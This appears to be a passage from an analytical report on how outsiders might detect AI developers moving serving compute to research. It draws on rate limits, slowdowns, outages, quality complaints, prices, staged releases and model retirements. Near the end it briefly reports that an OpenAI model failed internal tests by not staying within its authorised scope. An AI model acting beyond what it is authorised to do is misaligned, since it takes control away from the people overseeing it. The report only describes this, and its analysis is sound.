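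For a large developer the range is narrower still. *FleetOpt* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats every place in a chip's batch as a server, and each chip in its main example has between 16 and 128 places. A sizeable fleet therefore has thousands of servers, and the paper finds that queueing delays are negligible. It decides how many chips a service needs mainly by capping utilisation at 85%. Under that cap, the largest cut in capacity that customers would hardly notice is close to 15%. However, the cap is a choice that keeps the calculation stable, and developers don't publish how much spare capacity they keep.

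Real services pool their servers less perfectly than the formula assumes. A server keeps the text of a conversation it has already processed, so the next message takes much less computation to answer if it goes back to the same server. Sending messages back this way leaves some servers with queues while others stand idle. Zou and colleagues measured this with four chips that read prompts and four that wrote answers. When they sent every message in a conversation to the same server, queueing made up half of the average delay before the first token, although utilisation was only 45%. In their model, full pooling would have cut the wait in the queue to about 7% of the wait with separate queues. A better method for assigning requests recovers some of that difference, but a service that assigns them badly can slow down after a much smaller diversion than the table suggests.

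Batching changes what customers notice first. A server can usually add a new request to its current batch, and everyone in the batch then gets text a little more slowly. Ramani and Tantawi (2026), in *An Approximate Queueing Model of LLM Inference Serving for SLO-Driven Autoscaling*, describe the time that one step takes, in which each user in the batch typically gets one token:

time per step = fixed time + (requests in the batch × extra time per request)

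For a model with 8 billion parameters on one H100, the estimated fixed time per step is 6.7 milliseconds. With prompts of 1,024 tokens and answers of 256, each request in the batch adds an estimated 0.16 milliseconds. A server with 100 requests in its batch then takes about 23 milliseconds per step, so each user gets about 43 tokens per second.

If the developer removes a tenth of its servers, each remaining server receives 11% more requests. Those requests take longer to finish, so more are in progress at once, and the step time settles at about 32 milliseconds. Each user gets about 32 tokens per second, a drop of roughly a quarter. Nobody waits in a queue, because the batch has grown to about 150 requests and each server can hold 256.

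Ramani and Tantawi's predictions of the time between tokens were within 5% to 8% of their measurements on average, but their test left out the heaviest loads, when spare capacity is lowest. Their model also assumes that requests arrive at random around a steady average. Real traffic comes in bursts, which makes queues longer than the model predicts.

Spare capacity also changes with the time of day. In the traffic that Zou and colleagues recorded, requests rose steeply in the early morning and stayed high for hours. During some of the steepest rises, a larger share of requests came from new conversations, which servers had to process from the beginning, so the average request also took more work. A diversion that customers don't notice at night could cause a shortage by mid-morning unless the developer returns the chips in time.

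Ordinary growth can also use up spare capacity quickly. A service that runs at 85% utilisation at its busiest hour would run out in about eight weeks without moving any chips to research, if demand and compute grew at the rates in the worked example and efficiency did not improve. If the developer moved 10% of the serving compute to research on the first day, the service would run out in about three weeks.

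## What can rate limits, slow responses and outages reveal?

When requests exceed serving capacity, a developer can refuse some of them, make everyone wait longer, or let overloaded servers fail. The developer therefore has some control over whether customers see a rate limit, a slow response or an outage. All three also happen when there is no capacity shortage. The table lists what an outsider would expect to observe under four possible causes, inferred from how these services work rather than measured.

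| Observation | Diversion to research | Peak in demand | Software or hardware fault | Change in pricing policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time of day | Worst in busy hours, may last into quiet ones | Busy hours | Any hour | No link, unless the terms vary by hour |
| Customers affected | Free users and subscribers first | Free users and subscribers first | Whoever uses the faulty part | Plans whose terms changed |
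| Models affected | Often the largest | The newest and most popular | Often a single model | Often the most expensive to run |
| Region | Wherever customers share the chips | Follows the local working day | Often one site or cloud | Usually everywhere |
| Duration | Weeks or months | Hours, returning daily | Minutes to hours | Until the terms change again |
| Rivals | Unaffected, or gain customers | Affected if demand is rising generally | Unaffected, unless they share a supplier | May copy the change |

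Faults and policy changes are often recognisable from this pattern. A diversion of computing power to internal research is much harder to tell from a peak in demand, because both hurt customers mainly in busy hours. Lennart Heim, who researches AI chips, points out in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* that customers' requests spike when people are awake, while training runs continuously. Chips moved to a long training run are therefore missing in the quiet hours too, but customers would notice this only if the diversion were large.

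### Rate limits

Developers cap use over different lengths of time. A per-minute cap limits how many requests or tokens a customer can send, which protects servers from sudden bursts. It mainly affects companies that connect their own software to a model through the developer's API (application programming interface). A session cap limits a subscriber's use over a few hours, five in the case of Anthropic's Claude. A weekly cap limits total use over the week. A week has almost 34 five-hour periods, so a weekly cap mostly affects people who reach their session limit day after day or leave agents running overnight.

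Caps per minute or per session are the most useful to a developer whose servers overload at busy moments. A weekly cap also reduces token use at night, when many serving chips would otherwise be idle. That reduction helps the developer little unless the chips have other work, such as research. A weekly cap that counts night use in full is therefore slight evidence that the developer has another use for its chips at night. It is only slight because a single weekly cap is also simpler to explain to customers and limits losses on subscribers who use far more than they pay for.

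The size of a cut in a limit is a poor guide to how much compute it frees. In an invented example, 5% of subscribers reach their cap and together use 40% of the tokens on their plan. Halving the cap would free about a fifth of the plan's compute, or a little more, because it would also restrict some people who had stayed under the old cap. If those heavy users used only 10% of the tokens, the same cut would free about a twentieth.

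Heim explains that limits fall mainly on monthly subscriptions because a subscriber who uses a model ten times as heavily costs the developer roughly ten times as much but pays the same. Customers who pay per token cover the cost of their own use, and business contracts may promise a level of service. A developer that is short of chips will usually restrict subscribers and free users first, whether the shortage comes from moving chips to research or from growing demand. Heim thinks developers currently prefer limits to higher prices because limits let everybody keep some access.

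Tighter limits on customers who pay per token are better evidence of a shortage, because the developer gives up revenue by imposing them. Gergely reports in *Did capacity shortages turn Anthropic hostile to devs?* that when Anthropic leased the Colossus 1 data centre in May 2026, it substantially raised the API limits for its Opus models as well as its subscription limits. Presumably Anthropic had been turning away API business that it wanted. The increase doesn't show what had caused the shortage. Limits that stay the same after new chips arrive would fit a diversion to internal research better, although demand may simply have grown faster than the supply of chips.

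A software bug can make customers reach their usage limits sooner even when the limits haven't changed. In late March 2026, some of Claude's heaviest users reported reaching their five-hour limit in 20 minutes. Anthropic told subscribers that it was making sessions use up their limits faster at peak hours because of demand. It later also found a bug, described in Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. Claude Code, the company's programming tool, normally saves work by reusing text that a server has already processed. The bug kept removing part of that text, so servers had to process more of each conversation again, and Anthropic believes that this used up users' limits faster. Subscribers could not have worked out how much of the problem came from the new policy and how much from the bug.

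### Slow responses

Two measurements describe how fast a model answers. Time to first token is the delay between a customer's request and the first piece of the answer, including any wait in a queue and the processing of the prompt. Output speed is the number of tokens per second after that. Reasoning models can also keep a customer waiting while they write intermediate steps, which the customer never sees, before they answer.

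When a developer moves servers to research, output speed falls first, because the remaining servers run larger batches. Time to first token changes little until the batches are full and requests begin to queue. The same thing happens when requests increase and the number of servers stays the same.

Even a provider's own staff can find it hard to explain a slowdown. Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, studied a Microsoft service that runs many different models. Between April and June 2025 its token output rose by 27%. The median request still got its first token after about 0.1 seconds, but a quarter of requests waited more than 0.27 seconds in June, up from 0.21 in April. The researchers offer three explanations: saturated servers, inefficient reuse of processed text, and bottlenecks in the system's design. They had internal logs, while outsiders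 have far less data. They also left out the time between tokens, because it would have revealed how many tokens the service generated.

A fault usually slows a service abruptly and in one place. In the same study, 96% of severe incidents affected a single endpoint, the address where customers reach a model. A slowdown that appears on one model from one hour to the next is therefore probably a fault. Pricing policy can also change speed. For example, a developer may start selling faster answers as a separate product and let the standard service slow down.

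Independent trackers send standard prompts to developers' APIs at regular intervals and record how quickly the models respond. Because the prompts stay the same, the results aren't distorted when customers start sending longer documents. Trackers can show at what hours a model slows and whether rivals' models slow too, but API tests don't cover the subscription apps, where a developer is likely to cut back first.

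If output slows only at busy hours, ordinary demand could explain it. If it also slows in quiet hours, the developer is probably running fewer servers then. The developer may be diverting computing power to internal research, but the reduction could also be routine, since Anthropic was already switching some chips to training in the evening in 2025.

Responses can get faster during a shortage if the provider reduces how much the model reasons. On 4 March 2026 Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort in Claude Code from high to medium, because long reasoning sometimes made the program appear frozen. Answers then arrived sooner and used fewer tokens, so an outsider who tracked only speed would have seen better service.

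### Outages

Most outages are too short to be the direct result of diverting chips to research, because a diversion would last as long as the research needed them. Chu, Talluri and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services*, collected the records that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chatbot company Character.AI had published on their status pages up to August 2024, including more than 500 incident reports. For ChatGPT, Claude and the two developers' APIs, the median incident took 0.8 to 1.3 hours to resolve, depending on the service, and over 90% of incidents ended within ten hours. Each of the four services typically had a new incident about every two days.

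Incidents were most common on weekdays and between 8:00 and 16:00 Pacific time. This could be because services run short of capacity when customers are busiest, or because engineers probably make most of their software changes during working hours, and those changes can cause faults. The time of day at which outages happen is therefore weaker evidence of a capacity shortage than the time of day at which responses slow down.

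Outages seem to have become more common since then. Ookla, whose Downdetector website collects user complaints, counted days on which a service received more than ten times its median number of reports. According to ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows*, four major AI apps had six such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026, 39 of them for Claude. IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Ookla* lists rapid growth, failures at cloud providers and complex agent work as causes. The count may exaggerate the trend, because a service with more users gets more complaints. If Ookla calculated each median over the whole period, an outage of the same severity would have been much more likely to cross the threshold at the end than at the beginning.

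Anthropic's own figures also suggest that the Claude API has become less available. Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026) reports that it was available for about 99.05% of the 90 days to late April 2026, or roughly 20 hours of disruption. In Chu and colleagues' data, it was available 99.92% of the time between July 2023 and August 2024, which is equivalent to less than two hours of disruption in 90 days. The comparison is rough, because Chu and colleagues count a partial outage as 30% of a full one and the later figure may use different weights.

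Status pages also hide differences between customers. OpenAI's *Errors on API Endpoints* (2025) includes a notice that the company averages availability over all customer tiers, models and error types. Subscribers could lose a lot of service while large customers kept theirs, and the published figure might barely change.

Microsoft's internal records give the best view of what causes these problems. In *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) classified severe incidents between June 2020 and February 2024. Infrastructure problems such as worn-out chips caused 27% of them, wrong settings 25%, code bugs 22%, incorrect use by customers 14% and operators' errors 13%. One kind of wrong setting, in which engineers doing maintenance set up far fewer copies of a model than customers need, would look to outsiders just like a diversion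 of computing power to internal research.

Capacity shortages played a larger part in the 156 severe incidents that Ranganathan and colleagues examined. Around 60% were failures of the software that runs the models, mostly because requests timed out or servers ran out of resources. Running out of resources alone accounted for about 17% of all incidents. Engineers resolved about 10% of incidents by adding capacity and 28% by correcting code or settings, while nearly half needed only monitoring. Lack of capacity was therefore a common cause of severe incidents at Microsoft, but it did not cause most of them. A developer that serves a few very large models to a fast-growing public may run short more often.

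Error messages don't reliably identify the cause either. In Microsoft's data, servers ran out of resources in 17% of incidents, but only 12% of incidents produced the codes for too many requests or an unavailable service. Some shortages must therefore have appeared under other codes, such as the general server error that customers saw in 74% of incidents.

Developers rarely explain individual outages. Chu and colleagues found a published post-mortem (an account of what went wrong) for only 6% of incidents. Anthropic's *Service disruption on Claude services* (2026) reports that the company identified the cause of a 45-minute outage in June, but does not name it. Published explanations often name a fault. OpenAI's outage of December 2024 began when a new monitoring service overwhelmed the software that manages the company's servers, according to tianpan.co (2026), a personal blog. The blog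 also notes that outages followed OpenAI's launch of image generation in March 2025, when demand surged.

When a company doesn't explain an outage, the length of the repair can be a clue to the cause. On 10 April 2024, nine days after OpenAI let people use ChatGPT without signing up, the service failed for three hours. Engineers needed 2.7 hours to identify the problem and ten minutes to apply a fix. A company short of chips could hardly have obtained more in ten minutes, although it could have blocked some users or temporarily moved chips from research.

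A diversion could still cause more outages by removing spare chips. Ranganathan and colleagues describe how engineers recover from a failed machine by moving its work to healthy ones, and say that the number of spare chips limits how well this works. If a developer gave its spare chips to research, faults that customers would never have noticed would become outages. The developer could then truthfully blame a fault in every post-mortem without mentioning the missing spare chips. A lasting rise in the number of outages therefore deserves more attention than any single outage.

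Outages at several companies at once are poor evidence of diversion, because rivals have no reason to move their chips in the same hour. OECD's *Simultaneous Outages Hit Major AI Chatbots Globally* (2026), an automated summary of news reports, records that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all failed on 3 September 2026 but gives no cause. A shared supplier could have caused the failures, or users could have left one failed chatbot and overloaded the next. Such coincidences were unusual in the earlier data. Chu and colleagues report no correlation between providers, but in their data ChatGPT had an outage on 7 of the 29 days when Claude did (24%), compared with 11% of all days. Seven days is a small sample, and both services fail more often on weekdays, which may explain some of the overlap.

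### Complaints that a model has become worse

A developer can also keep its service fast and available by using less compute for each answer. Heim notes that ChatGPT's automatic mode decides which model should answer a question, and that Anthropic began to give users a smaller model by default. A customer who gets a weaker answer as a result sees no error or rate limit. Complaints about quality might therefore reveal a shortage or diversion of compute that rate limits, slow responses and outages do not.

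Anthropic has investigated two waves of such complaints. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traced the complaints of August and September 2025 to infrastructure bugs:

- Anthropic's system sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers meant for much longer texts. The error affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. After a routine change to the way the system spread requests across servers, it affected 16% in the worst hour.
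- A wrong setting on servers with Google-designed chips made models insert stray Thai or Chinese characters into English answers and produce obvious errors in code.
- New code for choosing each token exposed a flaw in the software that prepares models for those chips, so that a model sometimes missed the most likely token.

The company said it never lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load. The details fit its account, because a shortage of compute wouldn't put Thai characters in English answers, and the routing bug became much more common after a change on a known date. The bug barely affected customers on cloud platforms, reaching at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's platform and less than 0.0004% on Google's. Cloud customers can therefore keep better service than a developer's own customers for reasons unrelated to a shift of computing power to internal research.

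The second dispute was more serious. In early April 2026 Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD, published an analysis of her Claude Code logs, which covered 234,760 actions in 6,852 sessions, according to VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*. She found that from late February Claude had read fewer files before changing code, made more mistakes and needed more correction. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reported widespread speculation that Anthropic was deliberately weakening its models because it lacked compute. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied that Laurenzo had misread part of her data, since Anthropic had hidden the model's reasoning from users without reducing it. He also said the company had lowered the default effort because users complained that Claude used too many tokens.

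In a post-mortem on 23 April, Anthropic named three causes: the lower default effort (reversed on 7 April), the bug that discarded earlier reasoning (fixed on 10 April) and an instruction for Claude to keep its text short (added on 16 April and withdrawn on 20 April). It repeated that it never intentionally degrades its models and said the API was unaffected. Willison (2026) concluded that the complaints were justified but that the fault lay in the tool, not the models.

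The denial does not rule out a shortage, because a firm can save compute by changing the product around a model without changing the model itself. Two of the three changes, the lower effort and the shorter answers, reduced the number of tokens each task used, and Gergely points out that a weaker Claude Code also meant a lower load. Anthropic admitted that demand had stretched its infrastructure, particularly at peak hours (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*).

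But the evidence that Anthropic was deliberately saving compute is weak. The bug made servers repeat work, which would have used more compute, and the company restored the higher effort about a month before it announced the new capacity from Colossus 1. The post-mortem doesn't fully explain the decline Laurenzo reported, which began in late February, because the earliest change it lists dates from 4 March. In early February, Anthropic had introduced a feature that let the model decide how much to reason, but the post-mortem does not list it as a cause. Nothing in the dispute suggests that the missing compute went to research. The revenue chief of OpenAI, a rival with reason to criticise Anthropic, accused it of buying too little compute.

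Outside tests can detect a large, lasting decline, but small ones need a great many tasks. Suppose a tester runs a set of tasks before and after a suspected change. For an 80% chance of detecting a real drop, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the usual approximation for the number of tasks in each run is:

n ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the fractions of tasks that the model passes before and after the change. Anthropic found that the instruction to write less lowered one test score by 3%. If that means a fall from 60% to 57%, a tester would need about 4,200 tasks in each run. In the early weeks of the 2025 routing bug, the score would have fallen by only about half a percentage point even if every misdirected request had failed, and detecting that would have taken about 160,000 tasks. In the worst hour, about 400 would have been enough, but only if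 the tester had run them within that hour. Using the same tasks before and after reduces these numbers somewhat.

Routing makes testing even harder. Anthropic's system tended to send a user's later requests to the same server as the first, so some people got bad answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing. A tester with one account could have found serious problems or none. Anthropic's own tests missed the 2025 bugs at first, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Several weeks of internal testing had also found no harm from the instruction to write less.

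The outside measurements Nolan reports from April 2026 don't agree. The security company TrustedSec measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code. Veracode, which tests code for security flaws, found flaws in 52% of the tasks it gave the new Opus 4.7, against 51% for the older Opus 4.1 and 50% for Sonnet 4.5. Veracode's figures compare different models, so they can't show whether any one model got worse over time. TrustedSec's figure covers defects, security problems and unfinished tasks, so it is too broad to compare with the 3% that Anthropic found for one change on one test.

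A tester can separate a change in the model from a change in the product by running the same tasks through both the API and the app. If Anthropic's account is right, tests in March 2026 would have found a decline in Claude Code but not in the API. A developer trying to save compute without changing the model could produce the same pattern, so a tester would also need to count the tokens used for each task, which would fall if the developer were saving compute.

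## What can price rises, waitlists, retired models and delayed features reveal?

A developer can tighten a rate limit within hours, but it usually decides prices, release dates and which models to sell weeks or months ahead, and it often explains these decisions publicly. Outsiders can check the explanations, but the company cares how customers and investors will read them.

### Prices

A profit-seeking company with fewer chips than its customers want would normally raise its prices. At the old price it sells some tokens to people who barely value them and turns away others who would have paid more. A higher price discourages use until demand fits capacity. The size of the rise depends on the elasticity of demand, ε, which is roughly the percentage by which use falls when the price goes up by 1%. If capacity covers a fraction f of demand at the old price, and ε stays constant:

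new price ÷ old price = (1 ÷ f)^(1/ε)

The growing developer in the earlier example could meet only 76% of demand after one quarter. To end the shortage, it would have to raise its prices by about a third if the elasticity were 1, or by about 15% if it were 2. If it had also cut the share of its compute that serves customers from 50% to 45%, it could have met only 69% of demand, and with an elasticity of 1 it would have had to raise prices by about 45%. An outsider who saw only the 45% rise couldn't tell that growth accounted for most of it.

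Developers often avoid raising prices. Ojha argues in *The Compute Crunch* that they can't respond to the shortage by charging users more because they are competing to sign them up. Instead, they ration in less visible ways, with usage caps, slower service, features limited to some plans, and better treatment for strategic customers. Rivals can advertise against a published price increase, while a tighter cap affects only the people who reach it.

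A developer can easily raise the real price of a subscription without changing the advertised one. Morales (2026), in *AI costs spike as subscriptions hit pricing wall*, reports that the use included in a $200 ChatGPT subscription could cost as much as $14,000 at API prices. At that rate, someone who used the full allowance would pay about 1.4% of the API price. If OpenAI halved the allowance and kept the fee at $200, that person would pay twice as much per token. To tell whether access has become more expensive, outsiders have to track the allowance as well as the fee, but developers don't always state the allowance in tokens.

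API prices are easier to follow, and most of the prominent changes at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 were cuts. The June and July prices in the table come from *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026), except the Claude Fable 5 price, which comes from *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026).

| Date in 2026 | Model | Dollars per million tokens (input / output) | Comparison |
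|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Claude Fable 5 | 10 / 50 | Twice Opus 4.8, the next most advanced model |
| 26 June | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5 / 30 | Same as GPT-5.5, its predecessor |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 5 / 25 | Same as Opus 4.8 |
| 30 July | GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.20 / 1.20 | 80% below its price in June |
| September | Claude Opus 5.5 | about 4 / 20 | About 20% below Opus 5 |

OpenAI also halved the API prices of GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna in September, according to UA.News' *Витрати на ШІ-токени зросли лише на 1,5% у серпні-вересні*, which summarises a TechCrunch report. An economist at Ramp, which tracks business spending, told TechCrunch that price competition was one reason its customers' spending on tokens almost stopped growing in August and September while their token use kept rising.

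Developers cut these prices during a shortage of chips. In November OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 at a lower price than Anthropic's models. In *Downward momentum on AI prices could be coming*, Higgins quotes an AI executive at the software company Splunk, who said that month that the industry was "very much supply-constrained rather than demand-constrained". *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the average price of a token fell 39% in one month. The average also falls when customers switch to cheaper models, so list prices may have fallen less. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) notes that token prices and AI chip rents moved in opposite directions over the year, although investors treat both as measures of demand.

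Tokens may have become cheaper while chips became more expensive because each chip now produces more tokens and developers compete on price. Woolf points out that without its 80% price cut, GPT-5.6 Luna would have compared badly with a DeepSeek model on OpenAI's own chart of quality against cost. Falling prices are therefore poor evidence that a developer has chips to spare, and outsiders can't use them to rule out a shift of computing power to internal research.

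The gap between the prices of a developer's large and small models may be more informative than its general price level. An output token from Sol cost five times as much as one from Luna before the July price cut, and 25 times as much after it. Larger models use more compute per token, so a developer short of chips benefits when customers switch to smaller ones. It can encourage them to switch without raising any prices, by cutting only the small model's price. Competition from DeepSeek is the simpler explanation for this cut, but there would be stronger grounds to suspect rationing if a developer repeatedly widened the gap without such a rival.

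A single price rise means little, especially for models that many companies can run. Overfeed's *OpenRouter in November 2026* (2026) counted 252 price changes in one month on OpenRouter, a marketplace that sells access to models from many providers. Of these, 123 were increases, and about half of all the changes returned a model to a price it had had in the previous 30 days. Only ten changes affected closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private, so an increase at a company like Anthropic or OpenAI is unusual enough to deserve attention. Even then, the cause may be unclear. Under30CEO's *LLM API Pricing Climbs as Alibaba Lifts DeepSeek Rates* (2026) relays a price tracker's finding that Alibaba more than tripled its price for one DeepSeek model's output, and says the tracker's report contained no explanation from Alibaba. The cause could have been a shortage or the end of a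 discount.

Prices per token also mislead when a new model uses a different number of tokens for the same work:

cost of a task = tokens used × price per token

Opus 5.5 has a 20% lower price per token than Opus 5. If it used 25% more tokens per task, a task would cost the same, and if it used 50% more, a task would cost 20% more. These token counts are hypothetical, but bills do grow while prices fall. Mint's *Indian AI startups face margin squeeze* attributes the rising monthly costs of Indian companies partly to agents that run all the time.

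The price of text that a server has already processed matters too. Suppose an agent using Opus 5 rereads a million such tokens at $0.50 per million, reads 100,000 new ones and writes 20,000. Each of the three parts costs $0.50. Doubling the price of rereading would raise the agent's bill by a third without changing the prices of new input and output, which are the two that most comparisons quote. A tracker that ran the same tasks on every new model and recorded the total bill would avoid both problems.

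### Waitlists and limited releases

A developer that lacks chips can admit customers gradually, and some developers openly give the shortage as their reason. When OpenAI launched GPT-4.5 in February 2025, it offered the model first to subscribers who paid $200 a month. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said other users would have to wait until the next week because the company did not have enough computing capacity, according to Fortune (2025).

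Anthropic gave a different reason for limiting access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. It said the model was so good at finding and exploiting software weaknesses that a general release would help attackers. It gave access to about 50 organisations through Project Glasswing so that they could repair their systems first. According to Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release*, this was the first major language model since GPT-2 in 2019 whose developer delayed general release for fear that it might harm society.

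Several people suspected that Anthropic also lacked the chips to release Mythos widely. Analytics Insight's *Claude Mythos Delay Sparks Debate on Compute Limits and AI Safety Concerns* concludes that limited compute may have slowed progress but that safety concerns were shaping the final decision. According to a summary by AI Directory, the security expert Bruce Schneier told the Financial Times that Anthropic already struggled to meet demand and might not have enough computing power to share Mythos more widely.

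Officials in the US government had the same doubt. At the end of April the White House opposed a plan to give about 70 more organisations access, partly because of security concerns. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* also cites a Wall Street Journal report that David Sacks, the administration's AI adviser, and other officials believed Anthropic had less compute than its competitors. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that "compute is not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). That reply was about the 70 organisations, so it doesn't show whether Anthropic could have served everyone.

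The best evidence for a shortage comes from Anthropic. In March, a misconfigured system exposed drafts of its announcement of Claude Mythos. In the drafts, quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026), Anthropic called the model "very expensive for us to serve" and said it was working to make it much more efficient before any general release. It also described a slow release led by security concerns. Anthropic was therefore considering both cost and security before outsiders began to argue about them, and its later public explanation emphasised one of the two.

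Anthropic's choice of customers fits the security explanation better. A company that only wanted to save chips could have set a very high price and sold Mythos to anyone who would pay it, as OpenAI had done with GPT-4.5. Anthropic instead selected organisations that maintain important systems. It also donated $100 million in usage credits, but this is weak evidence that it had chips to spare, because the credits were worth only about 1% of its compute bill for the first half of 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that some researchers doubted how much Mythos added to the danger, because existing models may already have been able to do much of what it could. If they were right, Anthropic may have overestimated the risk, but its concern could still have been sincere.

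Anthropic released Fable 5, a public model of the same class, on 9 June. Dianne Na Penn, its head of product management for research, told Nolan that the company released it then because it had more confidence in its safeguards. Filters block answers in high-risk areas such as hacking and biology, and the weaker Opus 4.8 usually answers instead. But the release also came about a month after Anthropic leased Colossus 1, and the price was twice that of Opus 4.8, which fits the leaked drafts' description of a costly model. Better safeguards, new chips and a more efficient model may all have arrived in the same two months, so the release date doesn't show which of them led to the release.

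The security risk probably determined who got access in April, and the cost of serving the model may have lengthened the wait for everyone else. Neither explanation involves moving chips from customers to research. The doubters pointed to growing demand and to competitors that had more compute. For about two months, Anthropic's staff had a stronger model than the public could buy. Dean expects this of a developer that automates its research, but safety precautions produce the same gap.

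OpenAI also explained the staged release of GPT-6 Astra as a safety measure. In *Path to Astra* (2026), it classified Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety rules. On 3 September it began giving a limited set of organisations access, and it planned to add paying ChatGPT users and API customers over the following days. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests. OpenAI withheld certain abilities for longer than the model itself, and withholding abilities would save few chips.

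OpenAI's internal decisions support its explanation. In August it had also restricted Astra inside the company, and its researchers' use of chips for such models fell sharply. A developer hoarding its best model for research would not have done that. There is no comparable public record for Mythos, so outsiders have less reason to trust the stated motive in that case.

OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Reuters reported this, citing the Wall Street Journal, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Because the admission is embarrassing for a company that sells agents, it is more believable than a flattering excuse. But outsiders can't tell from it whether the chips that would have served the model went to other customers or to research.

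The order in which customers get access can help an outsider judge whether a developer is limiting a future release because it is short of chips or because it fears misuse. A developer rationing chips has a reason to start with the customers who pay most, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5, while one that fears misuse has a reason to start with customers it has vetted, whatever they pay. The order doesn't distinguish the two explanations when the vetted customers are also the most valuable ones, as large companies often are.

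### Retired models

OpenAI came close to publicly describing a diversion of computing power with GPT-4.5, which it later withdrew from its API. *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025), published on the day of the launch, called the model "very large and compute-intensive" and said OpenAI was considering whether to keep offering it in the API in the long term "as we balance supporting current capabilities with building future models".

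OpenAI decided to withdraw GPT-4.5 from its API within seven weeks of releasing it. *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API*, published in April 2025, set the removal for 14 July and said that GPT-4.1 did as well or better on many important tasks at much lower cost and with less delay. TechCrunch's *OpenAI plans to phase out GPT-4.5* quotes a spokesperson as saying that OpenAI was withdrawing the model "to prioritize building future models". The two reasons are compatible, but only the spokesperson's answer mentions research.

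Some accounts of the decision go further than the evidence supports. *GPT-4.5-preview model will be removed from the API on 2025-07-14*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, includes a line in which Kevin Weil, then the company's product chief, apologises and says OpenAI needs the GPUs back. The forum user who posted the line labelled it a summary, so it may not be what Weil said. OpenAI's own phrase about building future models could refer to engineers' time as well as chips.

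The price difference shows why moving customers from GPT-4.5 to GPT-4.1 would have appealed to OpenAI. GPT-4.5 cost $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 Preview (Deprecated)*, while GPT-4.1 cost $2 and $8. If prices roughly follow the compute a model uses, a customer who switched and sent the same requests freed well over nine-tenths of the chips that had served those requests, and OpenAI could then use those chips for research. Some customers lost a model they preferred. VentureBeat (2025) quotes one founder who called the removal "tragic" and said GPT-4.5 was one of the two models he used most.

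Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many chips it freed by withdrawing GPT-4.5 from its API. The number may have been small, because the high price probably kept API use low and OpenAI kept the model in ChatGPT until it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. OpenAI seems to have moved some compute from serving customers to research for ordinary reasons, at a time when its agents did little of the research, so it would have been a mistake to read the withdrawal as a sign of research automation.

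Most retirements can be explained without assuming that developers are diverting computing power to internal research. A server has to keep a model's parameters in memory whenever customers might use it, and a very large model can fill a whole rack. At $3 per chip-hour, a rack of 72 chips costs $216 an hour, or about $1.9 million a year, even if almost nobody uses the model. At GPT-4.5's output price, and ignoring income from input, customers would have to buy about 400 output tokens every second to cover that cost. A developer that keeps a dozen old models available also divides its customers among many small pools of servers, each of which needs its own spare capacity. Retiring some of those models lets the same chips serve more people.

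OpenAI (2026) announced in January that it would remove GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two smaller models from ChatGPT on 13 February, and left the API unchanged. It retired three GPT-5.1 models from ChatGPT on 11 March and again kept them in the API, according to its help pages. ChatGPT users could switch to newer models, and businesses that had built products on the old ones could keep using them. The freed chips could have served the newer models or gone to research, and the notices don't show which.

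GPT-4o's history shows that a company can retire a model without being forced to. OpenAI first removed it from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5, then brought it back because some subscribers said they needed more time to change how they worked. A company with no chips to spare could hardly have done that, so at least that part of the removal was a choice. VentureBeat reported similar complaints from developers about GPT-4.5, but OpenAI withdrew that model from the API anyway.

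The retirement of a popular model would be better evidence of a shortage if the developer withdrew it from both its app and its API at short notice, with no successor of similar quality. GPT-4.5's retirement only partly fit this description, because API customers had three months' notice and a cheaper model that was better at some tasks but, for some users, worse at writing. If the developer also tightened limits on its remaining models, it would probably be moving chips away from customers, whereas looser limits would mean the freed chips had probably gone to the successors.

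### Delayed features

Delays are the hardest of the commercial signs to interpret, because outsiders rarely know the original schedule. Analytics Insight notes that Anthropic never announced a delay for Mythos, only a limited release, and Anthropic doesn't seem to have promised a date for general release in the leaked drafts. Calling the model late means assuming that Anthropic would otherwise have released it as quickly as its earlier models.

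Most outsiders learned that OpenAI had planned an October release of GPT-6.1 Astra from the same report that said the release was off. Without that report, they would have seen only a month in which OpenAI launched no model, which happens often.

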